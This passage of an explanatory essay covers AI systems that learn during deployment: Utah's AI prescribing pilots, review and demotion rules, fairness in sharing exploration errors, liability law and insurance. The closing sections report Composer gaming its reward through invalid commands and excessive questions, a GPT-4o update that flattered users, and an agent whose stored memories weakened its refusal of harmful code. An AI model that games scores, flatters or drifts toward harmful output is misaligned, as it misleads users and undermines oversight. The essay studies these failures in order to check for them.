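Legion Health, an online psychiatric clinic, has a similar agreement for drugs such as antidepressants. Its system must hand over to a clinician at once if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania or a pregnancy, according to a fact sheet from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 2 December that the company still planned to start within the year.

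In October 2026 Utah announced several more agreements, including one with Nolla Health, whose app goes further than the renewal pilots because it issues first prescriptions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) explains that the app treats only adults whose acne isn't severe, and only with creams and other skin treatments. It has to choose each treatment from a list that people approved beforehand. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives the company 12 months from launch.

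The state also approved August AI, which will renew routine prescriptions, and Expect Fitness, which will design pelvic floor exercises for women. Neither had begun by 8 October. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) also reports contracts with University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health. Vaidya (2026) notes in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that three of the new pilots could eventually provide medicines or care plans without human review.

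The three prescribing pilots with published review stages reduce supervision at different speeds:

| Company | Task | Doctors approve in advance | Doctors review all cases afterwards | Doctors then review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renewing about 190 drugs | 250 patients, later 250 prescriptions per drug group | 1,000 patients | 5% to 10% a month |
| Legion Health | Renewing psychiatric drugs | 250 requests | 1,000 requests | A random sample each month |
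| Nolla Health | First prescriptions for acne | 100 patients | 500 patients, checked daily | A sample each week |

Nolla's system has the shortest period of advance approval, although starting a treatment usually takes more judgement than continuing one. By the rule of three, the serious error rate could still be up to 3% after 100 cases without a serious error. That is easier to accept for acne cream than for blood thinners, because the wrong cream usually does little lasting harm. The daily checks also let a doctor correct most mistakes within a day. The reviewers should pay most attention to photographs that might show something other than acne.

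### Rules for promotion and demotion

Under Legion's agreement, its system passes only if doctors agree with it in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. The Doctronic agreement lists agreement with doctors among its benchmarks but gives no pass mark. Doctronic's rates of 91% and 97% would both have failed Legion's test, although the two systems handle different drugs and their agreement rates may not be calculated in the same way.

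A pass mark like this is good at stopping a system that doctors often disagree with. Legion's system passes the first test if doctors disagree with it on at most four of 250 requests. If doctors would agree with it 99% of the time in the long run, it has an 89% chance of passing. If they would agree only 97% of the time, it has a 13% chance, and it would almost certainly fail the next test.

But an agreement rate counts every disagreement the same. One system could fail because its reviewers kept asking for routine blood tests, while another could pass despite missing a fatal drug interaction. Promotion should therefore also require that engineers have fixed every serious error reviewers found and retested the system.

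There also needs to be a rule for reducing a system's independence. The Utah office states that missing a benchmark stops a system from advancing, and it can end an agreement at any time. But the Doctronic agreement doesn't specify a result that would automatically return the chatbot to an earlier phase. Without such a rule, officials have to decide whether to move it back under pressure, when the company and its patients are used to the convenience.

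A monthly sample works well for detecting gradual deterioration. Suppose doctors check 100 renewals a month and normally agree with 99% of them. The state could require advance approval again if doctors disagreed with four or more in a month. A system still at 99% would trigger this rule by chance in fewer than 2% of months. If an update had lowered the agreement rate to 95%, the rule would have about a 74% chance of detecting the drop in the first month.

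Waiting for a pattern of serious errors would put more patients at risk, so a single one should be enough to restore advance approval for that group of drugs until engineers find the cause. Even a very good system will sometimes be demoted under this rule. If it makes one serious error in 10,000 renewals and doctors check 1,000 a month, they have about a 70% chance of finding at least one in a year. The rule is still reasonable as long as demotion causes little disruption, meaning that doctors go back to approving one group of drugs in advance while patients continue to get their medicine. If demotion meant closing the whole service, officials would be tempted to explain the error away.

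### Whether the reviewers are still looking

All these rules depend on doctors examining cases properly. If they approve everything without reading it, a system will have a perfect agreement rate however bad it is. People stop watching a machine that usually gets things right, as the test driver in Tempe did. If one renewal in 1,000 contains a serious error, a doctor who checks 100 a day will encounter one about every ten working days, and could easily miss it after so many uneventful cases.

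Doctronic's reviewers don't seem to have approved everything automatically, since they questioned 9% of the recommended renewals and called 31% of the referrals overcautious. But these figures come from the first months of a new and controversial programme, when people were likely to be careful. They are weak evidence of how carefully the same doctors will review two years later, especially if the workload grows. In ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), Oskowitz told the Associated Press that he imagines AI letting doctors manage thousands more patients than they can today.

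A reviewer paid by the company also has a conflict of interest, because asking for more information lowers the agreement rate, which can delay the system's promotion. That is a reason to have doctors chosen by the state check some of the cases.

Supervisors can measure how attentive the doctors are by adding invented cases with known mistakes to their review queue. The software keeps these cases from reaching a pharmacy. If the doctors catch 80 of 100 planted errors, they probably catch about 80% of similar real ones. If they then report four real errors, the best estimate of the actual number is five. If they report none in 250 cases, the highest plausible error rate is about 1.5% instead of 1.2%. If they catch only 30 of the 100 planted errors, their approvals aren't good evidence for giving the system more independence, and the company should reduce their workload before it counts any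 more cases.

The planted errors have to be as hard to spot as real ones. Reviewers will catch a child's dose that is ten times the normal one more easily than a missing kidney test. It also helps to have doctors decide a few cases before they see the chatbot's recommendation, because this shows how often they would have reached the same conclusion without it.

### When a doctor's approval adds errors

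A different objection is that requiring a doctor's approval may eventually make care worse. A reviewer can correct the system's mistakes, but can also overturn decisions that were right. Suppose the system is wrong in a share $e$ of cases. The doctor catches a share $c$ of its errors and wrongly overturns a share $o$ of its correct decisions. Approval reduces the total number of errors only if

$$e\,c > (1-e)\,o.$$

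A doctor reviewing an AI system's decisions might catch 60% of its errors and wrongly overturn 1% of its correct decisions. If the system makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, the doctor removes 30 and adds about 10, so the review is well worth doing. If engineers improve the system until it makes only 5 errors in 1,000 cases, an equally accurate doctor removes only 3, because there are fewer to catch, and still adds about 10.

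The Utah results show that this could happen. Of every 100 renewals the chatbot recommended, the first doctor held up about nine, and a second doctor judged that about six of those could go ahead. Such delays can harm patients. The state's memorandum cites an estimate that about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States are linked to patients not taking medicines as prescribed, though delayed renewals can account for only some of these.

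Errors also have to be weighted by severity, because a short delay is much less serious than a missed interaction. Suppose a serious error is 100 times as bad as a needless delay. Six needless delays per 100 renewals are then as bad as six serious errors per 10,000. Advance approval would be worth keeping if the doctors prevented more serious errors than that. The first 250 cases can't show whether they do, because even a record with no serious errors would be compatible with a rate of 120 per 10,000.

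There is also no good evidence that Doctronic's chatbot is better than doctors at renewals. In its proposal to the state, the company cites its own study of 500 urgent-care visits. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81% of the visits, and experts preferred the AI's diagnosis in 36.1% of those where the two differed. This is encouraging, but diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug for another three months.

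In the meantime, a second opinion can remove much of the harm that reviewers cause. In Utah, it reduced the share of recommendations held up from 9% to 3% and required a second doctor in only 9% of cases. It also keeps a human check on decisions that might injure someone.

The state could test whether approval still helps by removing it for a random half of the requests in a low-risk drug group and comparing how the patients fare. If approval reduced serious harm from 12 to 6 cases per 10,000, researchers would need about 39,000 renewals in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. One company in one small state may take years to reach that number, so several states would probably have to pool their results. They could do this only if they used the same definitions and pass marks.

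### Licensing an AI system

Common standards are one of the main attractions of licensing AI systems the way states license doctors. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press that Utah had in effect begun "giving something that is not human a medical license". He doesn't oppose AI prescribing, but argues that the systems should meet rigorous standards like those for doctors, who go through years of tests and training before they practise alone. TechTarget reports that Bressman argued in the journal *Health Affairs* for a licensing framework with common standards of readiness. Lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services.

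A licence could fix some weaknesses of the Utah pilots by having an independent examiner set the pass marks and choose the reviewers, so that no company's own doctors would decide whether its product was ready. Utah is already moving toward independent review, as the office now plans to have outside evaluators vet each new proposal.

An AI system's licence should list particular tasks, as Utah's agreements do, rather than cover a wide range of work as a doctor's does, because a system that succeeds at hard tasks may still fail at easy ones.

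Licensing would also have to fit with federal law. States license professionals, while the Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's system is a device that needed federal review. Doctronic's executives consider their chatbot part of medical practice, which states regulate, and wouldn't say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. A state licence wouldn't settle whether a system needs federal review or who must pay when it injures someone.

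Suspending an AI system's licence would also be harder than suspending a doctor's. When a board suspends one doctor, colleagues can usually take over the patients. If a state suspended an AI system that renewed prescriptions for 50,000 people, all of them would need another prescriber at once, so regulators might hesitate to act. Utah has a partial fallback. Its pharmacists may already give patients an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug they are taking, for 30 days or the amount last dispensed, without a prescriber's approval. A licensing law could require the company to keep enough doctors available to see those patients before the emergency supply ran out.

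## Who bears the cost of the errors, and who must pay

A company can stay within every limit of its AI system's licence and still injure people while the system learns. Most of the people harmed are early users. Later users get a better system, and the owner gets a more valuable product.

*Envious Explore and Exploit* (Ben-Porat, Ganfi and Markovetzki, 2025) measures this gap in a small example. A system serves two people a day and has two options. Each option's quality that day is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The first person always gets option one. If its quality is at least 0.5, the second person gets it too, and otherwise the second person gets option two. The first person can expect a quality of 0.5. The second can expect 0.75 on days when option one is good and 0.5 on other days, which averages 0.625. The extra 0.125 comes entirely from what the system learned by serving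 the first person.

If the same person goes first every day, the gap reaches 12.5 after 100 days. If the order is random, the gap grows roughly with the square root of the number of days. A system that can influence the order can keep the gap below a fixed bound, however long it runs. An office assistant that serves the same 50 colleagues could therefore spread the burden by rotating its trials among them, but a hospital can't do this with patients who come only once.

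### Which groups the trials fall on

A person who needs help today would always prefer the action that currently looks best. The system tries something else only because the result may help people who come later. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) therefore treats exploration as a burden that future users impose on the present one.

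They also show that one group's presence can change how much exploration another group bears. Suppose a navigation app directs 10,000 drivers across a river with two bridges. The 9,500 drivers in the majority can reach only the top bridge. Of the 500 in the minority, 475 can reach only the bottom bridge and 25 can choose. The app uses a common learning rule that favours whichever option it has less data on. It has plenty of data on the top bridge from the majority, so it sends most of the 25 over the bottom one. If it served only the minority, it would have more data on the bottom bridge and would send most of the 25 over the top one.

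The majority's presence therefore makes the minority worse off if the top bridge is faster and better off if the bottom bridge is faster. When the two bridges are nearly equal, no learning rule can reliably get the better result in both cases. So a company can't assume a minority will benefit just because the system has more data overall.

More hopefully, the same paper shows that if people's circumstances vary enough, a system that always chooses the best-looking action learns almost as well as any other, because the variety provides the information that experiments otherwise would. The harm to the minority then nearly disappears. The proof assumes a particular mathematical form of variety, which a developer would have to check for, but the result is a good reason to see what can be learned from ordinary cases before running trials on anyone.

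Some parties can avoid this burden by watching others learn. *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (Jung, Kannan and Lutz, 2020) compares a learner that relies on its own trials with a free rider that watches it. The first learner's regret grows with the logarithm of the number of cases, so it roughly doubles between a thousand cases and a million, while the free rider's regret stops growing. In the simplest setting, the free rider only needs to see which options the other learner chooses, not the results. When the two serve different kinds of people, it also needs to know the results and whom they came from.

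A hospital that waits to buy an AI system until the system has learned on another hospital's patients is a free rider. Waiting is sensible and protects the hospital's own patients, but if every hospital waits, the system never learns. If only the poorest hospitals can't wait, their patients bear the errors that improve the system for everyone.

### Dividing the burden between two groups

Baek and Farias (2021) ask in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* how two groups should share the trials. Suppose doctors are testing a new treatment that turns out to do nothing and scores 0. The best existing treatment scores 0.5 for patients in group A and 0.7 for those in group B, who can take a drug that group A can't. A patient who tries the new treatment therefore loses 0.5 points in group A and 0.7 in group B.

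A large difference between treatments takes fewer trials to detect than a small one. In Baek and Farias's model, the number of trials needed falls with the square of the difference, so if group A would need 200 trials by itself, group B, where the difference is larger, would need about 102. If the groups share their results, 200 trials are enough for both. The table shows four ways to arrange these trials.

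| Arrangement | Trials on A | Trials on B | Points A loses | Points B loses | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group learns alone | 200 | 102 | 100 | 71 | 171 |
| Smallest total loss | 200 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Bargaining solution | 149 | 51 | 74 | 36 | 110 |
| Smallest loss for the worst-off group | 117 | 83 | 58 | 58 | 117 |

The arrangement with the smallest total loss puts every trial on group A. Group A's patients lose as much as they would have lost alone, while group B gets the answer without any loss. Baek and Farias proved that this holds generally in their basic model, where any method that minimises total regret in the long run gives no benefit from sharing to the group whose best available option is worst. Trials add the least to the total loss when they are done on people who have little to lose, so a system that only counts total errors will concentrate trials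 on them even if nobody told it to.

The bargaining solution comes from the mathematician John Nash. It chooses the division that makes the product of the two groups' gains, compared with learning alone, as large as possible. If $b$ of the 200 trials fall on group B, that product is

$$0.5b \times (71.4 - 0.7b),$$

which is largest when $b$ is 51. Both groups are then better off than they would be alone, and the total loss is about 10% above the minimum. When Baek and Farias simulated 3,000 cases with the same scores, the fair method added only 4.7%.

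They also applied the idea to warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose can vary tenfold between patients, using records of about 5,700 people. Under the bargaining solution, the racial group that gained least from shared learning gained more than three times as much, while the total gain fell by 0.8% and another group's gain fell by 29%. These results come from a model fitted to the records, and nobody treated patients this way. Still, they suggest that developers who say fairness would ruin the learning should have to support that claim with figures.

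The bargaining solution uses how each group would fare alone as its baseline, which is hard to accept if group A has worse treatment because of past neglect. It still puts three-quarters of the trials on group A. The rule in the last row of the table, studied in *Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits* (Blanchard and Goyal, 2025), makes the largest loss of any group as small as possible. This rule leads to a slightly higher total loss but seems the better choice for a public hospital. The paper also shows that sharing roughly halves each group's worst-case loss when four groups can use all the same options, but doesn't reduce it when they have no options in common.

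Groups given the same number of trials can bear different burdens. In the example, after 100 trials each, group A would lose 50 points and group B 70. *Signed Exposure* (2026) finds the same problem in a model of systems that direct attention to people who may be harmed by it. Equal exposure left one group with 1.47 times the burden of the other, and the system could learn to equalise the burdens with negligible loss.

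Protecting each person, instead of each group, slows learning more. *Price of Fairness in Bandits* (Sarkar, Dutta and Chowdhury, 2026) replaces the ordinary average of results with one that gives extra weight to the people who can expect the least. If the weighting is strict enough, the unavoidable shortfall from the best result rises steeply with the number of options. With 16 options and a weighting of 3 on the paper's scale, the learner would need roughly 256 times as many cases to get as close to the best result, ignoring constants and logarithms. A supervisor who cares about early users should therefore keep the list of untried options short.

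Even this rule protects people only before the system chooses. A patient with an equal chance of getting a good treatment or a useless one has a decent expected result, but may still get the useless one. Someone then has to decide what to do for that patient.

### What patients in teaching hospitals agree to

For much of the history of modern medicine, the errors doctors made while learning fell mainly on the poor. Students and young doctors practised on poor patients in public and charity wards, while patients who could pay had their own doctors.

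Some of the difference remains. In *The Learning Curve* (2002), the surgeon Atul Gawande describes arranging follow-up care for his baby son, who had a serious heart condition. A trainee who had looked after the boy in hospital offered to continue, but Gawande chose a senior cardiologist. He knew that trainees need patients, and that most parents wouldn't have known they had a choice.

American medical residents must now tell patients what part they play in their care, under the accreditation council's rules. Patients are often told something vaguer, such as a line in a consent form saying that trainees may take part. Porta and colleagues (2012), in *Training Surgeons and the Informed Consent Process*, asked patients at an American hospital whether they would accept a resident in their operation. When the question was general, 94% said yes, but agreement fell as low as 18% as the resident's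 described share of the operation grew. People may be more cautious when answering a questionnaire than when talking to a surgeon they trust, but with a gap that wide, a hospital learns very little from patients' agreement to a general statement.

Hospitals used to let medical students practise pelvic examinations on women under anaesthetic without asking for their consent. It took until 2024 for the US health department to tell hospitals that they must get specific consent.

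Asking patients honestly whether a trainee may treat them can slow learning down. If 18% agree, a hospital has to ask about 5,500 people to find 1,000. Some doctors therefore argue that patients have a duty to help train doctors. Everyone who sees a competent surgeon benefits from the earlier patients on whom that surgeon learned, so a patient who accepts a skilled surgeon but refuses a trainee is a free rider, much like the one in Jung and colleagues' model. Gawande goes further, suggesting that if only insiders can really choose, it may be fairer to give nobody the choice.

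The free-rider argument has some force, but it supports something much weaker than compelling patients to accept trainees. Sick people didn't choose to need a surgeon, and many have already paid for their care through taxes or insurance. Gawande's point is a better argument against giving doctors' families special treatment than against letting a frightened patient refuse a trainee. A hospital could assign trainees by lot, tell everyone clearly, and let anyone, including its own staff, refuse on the same terms.

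The argument that patients have a duty to help with training is even weaker for AI systems. Helping to train a surgeon contributes to a profession that will treat other patients, but helping to train a company's product adds to the company's property, and the company may later charge the patient's hospital more for it. A resident also can't treat someone without learning from it, whereas software can handle one person's case in the established way and keep the uncertain options for people who have agreed to them. A clinic can therefore usually respect a patient's refusal and still serve them. It should ask about the trials separately from the service, and explain plainly what the assistant might do differently and what could go wrong.

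### People who can't refuse

Elaine Herzberg had no way to refuse Uber's experiment in Tempe. A company can't ask every pedestrian, and a sign doesn't help, because someone who reads it still has to cross the road. Consent is therefore the wrong standard for bystanders. An elected authority can permit the trial on their behalf, but because that decision exposes them to risk, it should come with conditions they could reasonably insist on. The risk to them should be no higher than a competent human would create, and anyone who is hurt, or their family, should get full compensation without a long fight.

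Employers can ask co-workers to consent to working around a learning robot, but the workers may not be free to refuse. A warehouse worker, for example, may worry that objecting will mean losing shifts. Employers can reduce this pressure by negotiating the terms with a union or an elected safety representative, and by offering anyone who refuses other work at the same pay. In most American states, an injured worker gets benefits without proving carelessness, but in exchange usually can't sue the employer. This protection from lawsuits doesn't cover the robot's maker.

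The hardest case is someone with no other provider, such as the Utah adults without a primary care doctor whom the state hoped its prescription pilot would help. A person may sensibly accept a learning system because the alternative is no medicine. The offer is then worthwhile, but their consent isn't evidence that the risk is low, since people with no alternative will accept a good deal of risk. Providers should therefore not be able to use that consent to justify a lower standard of safety or a smaller claim for compensation.

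### The learner driver and the junior doctor

English courts have had to decide how much care a victim can expect from a beginner. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), a woman on her third driving lesson failed to straighten the wheel after a turn and hit a lamp post, breaking the kneecap of the family friend who was teaching her. He sued, and she argued that a learner could only do her best.

The Court of Appeal held the learner driver to the standard of a competent, experienced driver. In Lord Denning's words, her "incompetent best is not good enough". A pedestrian can't tell how many lessons an approaching driver has had, and a standard that rose with each lesson would be almost impossible to apply. The judges also considered that the law already required drivers to carry insurance, so the learner wouldn't have to pay the damages herself.

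The friend knew that she was a beginner, but the court didn't treat this as agreement to bear the loss, because he had checked before the lessons that her insurance would cover him. The court did halve his damages, because he was sharing control of the car and was partly to blame. A passer-by with the same injury would have recovered full damages. Likewise, telling patients that an AI system is learning doesn't mean they have agreed to bear the loss from its errors, and a supervisor's carelessness may reduce the supervisor's own claim but not anyone else's.

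*Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1986) concerned a baby born almost three months early. A junior doctor monitoring the oxygen in the baby's blood put a tube into a vein instead of an artery, so the readings were too low and the staff gave too much oxygen. He had asked a more senior doctor to check the tube, but the senior doctor missed the mistake. The baby became almost blind.

Most of the judges in the Court of Appeal decided that the law should judge doctors by the post they fill, not by their personal experience. A doctor in a specialist baby unit must therefore show the skill that the post requires. But a junior can meet this standard by recognising the limits of his knowledge and asking a senior for help, as this one had. The court found only the senior doctor negligent. One judge disagreed about the standard because he thought it unfair to blame beginners for lacking experience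 they could only get by working. He preferred to hold the hospital responsible for putting them in the post.

For AI systems, his approach and the majority's lead to much the same result. A booking assistant isn't a person and can't be negligent in law, so a court has to look at the people who gave it the post. The clinic should be held to the standard of a competent receptionist for the assistant's work. If the assistant asks and a human gives the wrong answer, the clinic is still responsible for the human's mistake. If the assistant doesn't ask when a sensible beginner would have, the clinic can't rely on the junior doctor's defence. Most of the agents that Trinh and colleagues tested failed to ask in such cases.

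In 1988 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ordered a new trial because the baby's family had to prove that excess oxygen caused the blindness, and it was only one of several conditions that could have done so. For victims of a learning system, proving what caused the harm is likely to be a bigger problem than the standard of care.

### Europe's new rule for products that keep learning

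Negligence also fails to cover harm if a developer tests carefully and supervises well but still releases a system that learns something harmful, because nobody has been careless. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive deals with this by making manufacturers pay for harm from defective products whether or not they were at fault. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) lists the main changes. The Directive covers software, including AI, and lets people claim for psychological harm, property damage of any amount and lost data, as well as physical injury.

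Under the old rules, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that the defect wasn't there when it sold the product. That defence would almost always have worked for a system that learned its faulty behaviour after the sale. The new Directive removes it for defects that arise from software, updates or missing updates while the product remains under the manufacturer's control. A company that runs an AI system on its own servers and tunes it every month clearly has that control. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must also consider its ability to keep learning after release. Under the Directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

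A hospital can also become liable if it retrains its own copy of a system outside the developer's control and changes it substantially. The hospital may then legally count as the manufacturer of the modified system.

Manufacturers keep one defence against liability that matters for learning systems, which is to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is scientific and technical knowledge in general, not the company's own, so "we couldn't predict what it would learn" shouldn't be enough when tests for that kind of failure exist. Countries may drop the defence. According to Freeman and colleagues, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and several others are keeping it, while Finland's draft law leaves it out, as current Finnish law does.

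The Directive applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after" that date, but a correction moved the start a day earlier (Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). A directive binds people only once their country has passed a law to carry it out, and many countries are late. In August only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve countries had drafts, and the other twelve had published none. The German parliament passed its law in October (press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). Austria consulted on a draft until 12 November, but its government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Northern Ireland has to meet the same deadline, although the rest of the United Kingdom does not (CMS, *Transposition Time*).

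For a while, two people injured by the same update could have different claims because one lives in Munich and the other in Salzburg. Older products also stay under the old rules. But a system that has changed substantially since its release, through an update or its own learning, may count as a new product from the date of the change, so its original launch date may not keep it under the old rules.

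### When nobody can tell which failures the trial caused

The Directive makes it easier for victims to prove their claims. Courts may presume that a product is defective if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use, and may presume that a defect caused the harm if the harm is typical of such a defect. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the victim may need to show only that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the harm. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden propose wording that would make this help easier to get.

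Even these rules can fail when the errors come from exploration. If a trial produces 30 failures where the usual method would have produced 20, each of the 30 customers can show only a one-in-three chance that the trial caused their failure. A court that asks whether the trial *probably* caused the harm would have to reject all 30 claims, even though the trial clearly harmed some of the customers. It's also doubtful whether the system was defective, since it may have worked as its designers intended and stayed within its error limit.

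A company can solve this by promising compensation before the trial starts. It could pay each of the 30 a third of their loss, which adds up to the harm the trial caused. Paying all 30 in full would be kinder and simpler to explain. It would cost three times as much, but the company chose to run the trial and the customers didn't design it. For small losses, the extra payment will often be less than the cost of arguing about it.

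Such a promise would also cover losses that the Directive leaves out. The Directive compensates only for injury, damaged property and lost data, so a patient who loses a day's pay because of a wrong booking, but is otherwise unharmed, gets nothing under it.

### Clinician, hospital, developer and insurer

In *JAMA Internal Medicine* in November 2025, Bressman and three co-authors proposed licensing AI systems the way doctors are licensed. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* describes how liability would shift under their proposal. The supervising clinician and the institution would be liable while a system has a restricted licence or performs a higher-risk function. Liability would pass to the developer as the system gains autonomy, for instance in lower-risk work.

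Who must pay for an error depends partly on who has control. A doctor who checks every prescription can stop a bad one, but once nobody checks, only the developer can prevent it. Making developers pay in that case would also make them more cautious about asking for more autonomy for their systems.

The argument is less convincing for the early stage, when the system makes most of its mistakes and the clinician can't see or change what it has learned. A doctor who approves 100 renewals a day would be held responsible for a product that somebody else designed. The Tempe crash shows how this can turn out. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the test driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver deserved some of the blame, but so did Uber for its weak supervision.

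A better rule would let an injured patient claim the full amount from the institution or the developer, whichever is easier to pursue, and leave those two to divide the cost by contract. The patient shouldn't have to work out whether a bad renewal came from the model, an update or a tired reviewer. The clinician would be liable only for personal carelessness, such as approving cases without opening them.

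Any such rule depends on somebody having the money to pay, and insurers disagree about whether to cover harm from AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover by using standard clauses from Verisk, a company that drafts policy wordings. Several large insurers had asked regulators for permission to write their own exclusions. Others sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that covers legal costs and damages when an AI product performs badly. Doctronic has announced a malpractice policy for its chatbot.

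A clinic therefore can't assume its existing policy covers an assistant that learns. Reed Smith advises companies to check their product, cyber and professional policies against the new Directive. The clinic should also ask whether its policy still applies after an update. An insurer that priced version 1 in January may refuse to pay for something version 7 did in June. To cover the whole period, an insurer will have to see the error limit, the update records and the results of each review, which would give the clinic another reason to keep them in order.

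### Whether full liability stops useful learning

The rule in *Nettleship* suggests a general principle that a learner's inexperience should never reduce the victim's claim, since a broken knee hurts as much whoever was driving. One objection is that if companies must pay for every error their systems make while learning, they will stop the systems from learning, and later users will suffer more errors than this prevents.

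This is a serious reply because people can sue over an experiment that harmed them, but not over failures that an untried method would have prevented.

Suppose a trial of a new method causes ten extra failures if the method is worse, and prevents 1,010 failures across the trial and the next 10,000 cases if it is better. If each failure costs a customer $1,000 and the method has a 10% chance of being better, a company with full liability can expect to pay $9,000, while its customers can expect to gain $101,000. The trial is clearly worth running, but the company will run it only if it can turn at least 9% of that benefit into income. A firm with paying customers can often do this, but a charity that offers free legal advice probably can't, so full liability might well stop it from running the trial.

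So the deterrent is real in some cases, but reducing the victims' claims is a bad way to remove it. That makes ten people who each lost $1,000 subsidise the 10,000 who come after them, who could cover the whole loss for a dollar each. The United States pays for some vaccine injuries through a small tax on every dose, because vaccination also harms a few people for the benefit of many. A public body that wanted AI systems to learn in free clinics could set up a similar fund, and the hospitals that buy later and gain from other hospitals' trials could pay into it.

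The EU Directive's defence for undiscoverable defects instead leaves some victims to bear the loss so that companies will innovate. Finland has long managed without the defence. This is mild evidence that the stricter rule is workable, although few companies design a product for Finland alone.

The principle doesn't make every bad result an error. A patient who does badly after a treatment that any good doctor would have chosen has no claim against the learner who chose it, whether human or AI. The principle also doesn't protect people, such as the friend in the passenger seat, from the consequences of their own carelessness.

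It doesn't go far enough, though, for customers harmed by a trial. A learner driver who hits a lamp post was trying to drive well, whereas a system that tries an uncertain option partly to see what happens is using the customer to learn. That gives the customer a stronger claim than the victim of an ordinary mistake. The company should compensate these customers even if the system met the standard of a competent human and nobody was at fault. To pay them, it has to know who they were, so the software must label each trial when it happens.

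## Checking what the system has learned from its errors

A company that labels its trials so it can compensate people can use the same labels to check what the system learned from each trial. Supervisors allow an exploratory error partly because it should teach the system something useful. If the system learns the wrong lesson, the error has harmed one customer for nothing, and later customers will be harmed too.

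### How a scoring rule teaches the wrong lesson

In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the software company Cursor retrains Composer, the AI model that writes and edits programs in its code editor, on data from live use. Software turns users' reactions into scores, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to favour behaviour that scored well. Cursor releases the new version to users if it passes the company's tests. The cycle takes about five hours.

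Cursor compared versions of the model on live users. With the retrained model, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. The company had already trained a simpler model this way, which suggests the next edit as a programmer types. According to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, the simpler model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

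A simplified version of that model's scoring shows how it learned to hold back. An accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, a suggestion scores on average

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model does best by staying silent whenever $p$ is below 25%, which is what its designers wanted.

Composer works by sending commands to tools, for example to read a file. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid command, which unintentionally gave it a score of zero. Composer learned to send invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. If a success scores 1, a failure scores −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of success, trying the task scores −0.6 on average, which is worse than the 0 it gets for an invalid command. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

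Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it lost no points for code it hadn't written. Some of these questions were useful, but nothing in the scoring discouraged it from asking more, so it made fewer and fewer edits. The engineers noticed the decline in their monitoring data and changed the scoring again.

Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of cheating is harder to get away with in live training than in a simulator, because real users object when they don't get what they need. They add that if the score captures what users want, a higher score means a better model. This argument works well for broken commands, which annoy a programmer at once, but it doesn't work when people like the behaviour that harms them.

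### The update that flattered people

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the signal could reward agreement. OpenAI believes that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main training signal that had limited flattery.

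The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, which was to be expected because the model had learned to please users. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but no release test measured flattery, and OpenAI released the update. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and the next day began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

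The trial with users and the training signal both measured whether people liked the answers, so the trial couldn't reveal what was wrong with the signal. Checking what a system has learned requires evidence that wasn't used to teach it. If a clinic's booking assistant learns from patients' ratings, for example, a nurse should check separately whether urgent patients got early appointments.

### What memory alone can teach

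A system can learn to behave badly without any change to its weights. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave a coding agent three rounds of ordinary programming tasks and let it store the strategies it had worked out. The agent refused 99.4% of requests to write harmful programs before it had any stored strategies, but only 54.4% when it could see them. The share of attempts that produced a working harmful program rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

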